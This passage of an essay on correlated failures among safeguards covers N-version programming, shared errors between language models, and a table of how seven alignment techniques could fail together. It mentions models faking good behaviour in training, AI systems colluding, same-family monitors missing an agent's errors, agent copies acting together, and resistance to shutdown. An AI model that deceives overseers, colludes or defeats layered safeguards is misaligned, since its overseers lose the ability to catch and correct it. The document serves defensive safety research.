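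Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, so they drew limited conclusions. They wrote that N-version programming might still work if engineers stopped assuming independence in their calculations. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some of the critics of making inaccurate statements about it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, argues more broadly that no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently at the failure rates life-critical systems need. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 cases should fail together once in 100 million if they are independent, and nobody can run enough tests to check.

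### Language models that make the same mistakes

A modern version of N-version programming has models from different developers check each other. The company could have two models read each invoice and hold the payment if they report different amounts. An error then gets through only if both models report the same wrong amount.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies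 and had different designs, which suggests the problem won't go away as models improve.

The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, because question writers include wrong answers that look right, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters more for the invoices. Suppose each model misreads 2 percent of them, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.04 percent of invoices, and 0.024 percent go undetected. If the second model is wrong on half of the invoices that the first gets wrong, 0.6 percent go undetected. The second model still catches 70 percent of the first one's errors, but the company misses 25 times as many as it would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

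Shared errors also make a model's reliability harder to measure. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or with the same underlying design. A developer who uses a model to monitor an agent from the same family should therefore expect the monitor to miss some of the agent's worst errors.

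*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) later measured shared errors in forecasts instead of quiz answers. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The formula that discounts repeated test runs also applies to correlated forecasts. It makes three models with a correlation of 0.77 equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

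The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the human figures come from other research, presumably on other questions. If nobody could have predicted an event, every sensible forecaster will be wrong about it in the same direction. The correlation was slightly higher (0.78) on the 414 questions that showed no sign of the models already knowing the answers from training.

### Seven techniques and the ways they could fail

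These measurements concern mistakes that models make today. Dung and Mai wanted to know whether the techniques for making future AI systems safe would also fail together. They chose seven techniques, some of them already standard and others still proposals:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
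- *Weak-to-strong*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its teacher.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- *Amplification*: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

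They then judged whether each of seven conditions would give a technique a real chance of failing. In the table, × means it would, ? means they were unsure, and a dash means it wouldn't.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much cost or lost performance | – | – | – | ? | – | × | × |
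| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | × | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | × | × | × | – | × | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely | × | × | × | × | × | – | × |

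The last condition is the most widely shared and affects every technique except Scientist AI. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong have identical columns, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai think they deserve more research as a pair, if they can be combined. Scientist AI and amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost the most, which may keep companies from adopting them.

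The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, which they call "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some ratings don't match the researchers' explanations. They write that amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but in the table they rate it as prone to neither. They also describe large jumps in capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, but leave this open in the table.

The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that good behaviour doesn't carry over safely and a 1 percent chance that models learn to fake it, and that either would certainly defeat representation engineering, which would then fail about 10.9 percent of the time. Adding debate would protect against only the second condition, so the chance of failure would fall only to 10 percent, even though the two techniques share just one ×. A funder would need estimates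 of how likely the seven conditions are before using the table to divide money.

Most of the seven are also ways of training a model, and several may be used on the same one. The gate checks the agent when it makes a payment, but human feedback and AI feedback don't check each other that way. They produce a single network that either behaves well or doesn't. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other measures for limiting harm from imperfect models, though they consider them promising. These measures are closer to what an engineer means by fault tolerance.

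### When the worse safeguard is the better choice

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more dependable one that fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose the company has a filter that misses 10 percent of fraudulent invoices, and can add one of two others. Filter B misses only 5 percent, but the existing filter misses all of those too. Filter C misses 30 percent, independently of the existing filter. Adding B would let 5 percent of fraudulent invoices past both filters, while adding C would let through only 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3), so C is the better choice even though it misses more by itself.

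This follows from the definition of a joint probability:

P(both fail) = P(old one fails) × P(new one fails, given that the old one has failed).

The candidates differ only in the last factor, which is 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so the overall accuracy a seller would advertise is irrelevant here. The rule stops working if the overlap is small enough. If B missed only a quarter of the invoices that the existing filter misses, 2.5 percent would get past both, and B would be the better choice. B and C are equally good when B misses 30 percent of those invoices, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between B and the existing filter.

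The calculation also leaves out what each filter costs and how many honest invoices it delays. Filter C might hold up many of them, or need years of research before it works. Being different from the other filters isn't enough to justify funding one, since a filter that flags invoices at random fails independently of the others but is still not much use. The foundation would have to compare grants by how much each one reduces the chance that all the filters fail, per dollar spent.

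Attackers are a more serious problem for the rule. The 3 percent figure depends on fraudsters not knowing what the filters miss. A fraudster who can test both filters will look for an invoice that passes both, then send it every time. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) considers the same problem for a powerful misaligned AI. It acknowledges that such an AI might break every safeguard at once, but argues that the AI doesn't know exactly which safeguards it faces.

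That answer is reasonable for a single system on its first attempt. It is weaker when many copies can try different things and share what they learn. METR reported in August 2026 that many copies of one developer's agents had acted together in July. A copy of an agent is therefore a poor guard for another copy, since they share every fault in their weights and may cooperate. Nobody can persuade the payment gate to cooperate, but an altered account file would still defeat both the gate and the agent.

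### Who works on it, and what money could buy

The published counts have no category for fault tolerance in AI. The nearest category is control, which Arb Research estimates has only 5 to 50 full-time equivalents. Dung and Mai wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had specifically examined which safety techniques share failure modes.

Other research on shared errors between models goes by different names. Kim and colleagues mention two other studies from 2025, one of which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their own paper is partly about what happens to job applicants when every employer screens them with similar models, and someone searching for papers on fault tolerance would miss it. Fault-tolerance engineers outside AI have studied common causes of failure for decades, but their values of β come from hardware such as sensors and valves.

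The cheapest useful grant would probably pay for testing safeguards on the same cases. Developers often report how many attacks each safeguard stops, but those figures can't show how many attacks get past all of them. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 percent of 10,000 attacks. If they fail independently, about 100 attacks will pass both, give or take 20. If β is 0.1, about 181 will. With only 1,000 attacks, the figures would be about 10 and 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This approach suits the safeguards AI developers have now, which miss many attacks. For very reliable safeguards, where Butler and Finelli's objection applies, a checklist of similarities like the one for industrial equipment would be more practical. It could cover whether two safeguards use the same base model, training data, specification or staff.

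A funder could also repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs that AI systems write. Cost used to be a big obstacle to N-version programming, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Comparing 27 payment gates from several companies' models would show whether the models put the same bugs in the same places. It wouldn't reveal a mistake in the specification, since all 27 programs would follow it. Using several specifications could help catch such a mistake, but they would need different authors. One early experiment used specifications in three languages, but the same person had written all three.

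Larger grants could go to safeguards that work differently from the ones companies already use. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for Scientist AI, because competing companies are unlikely to accept its lower performance. They also want developers to keep some methods in reserve, in case current training starts to produce models that resist shutdown.

Another problem is what an AI agent should do when its safeguards disagree. The invoice agent can wait for a clerk. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new computer system may do more damage by stopping than by continuing, so its designers would have to plan a safe stopping point before the move begins.
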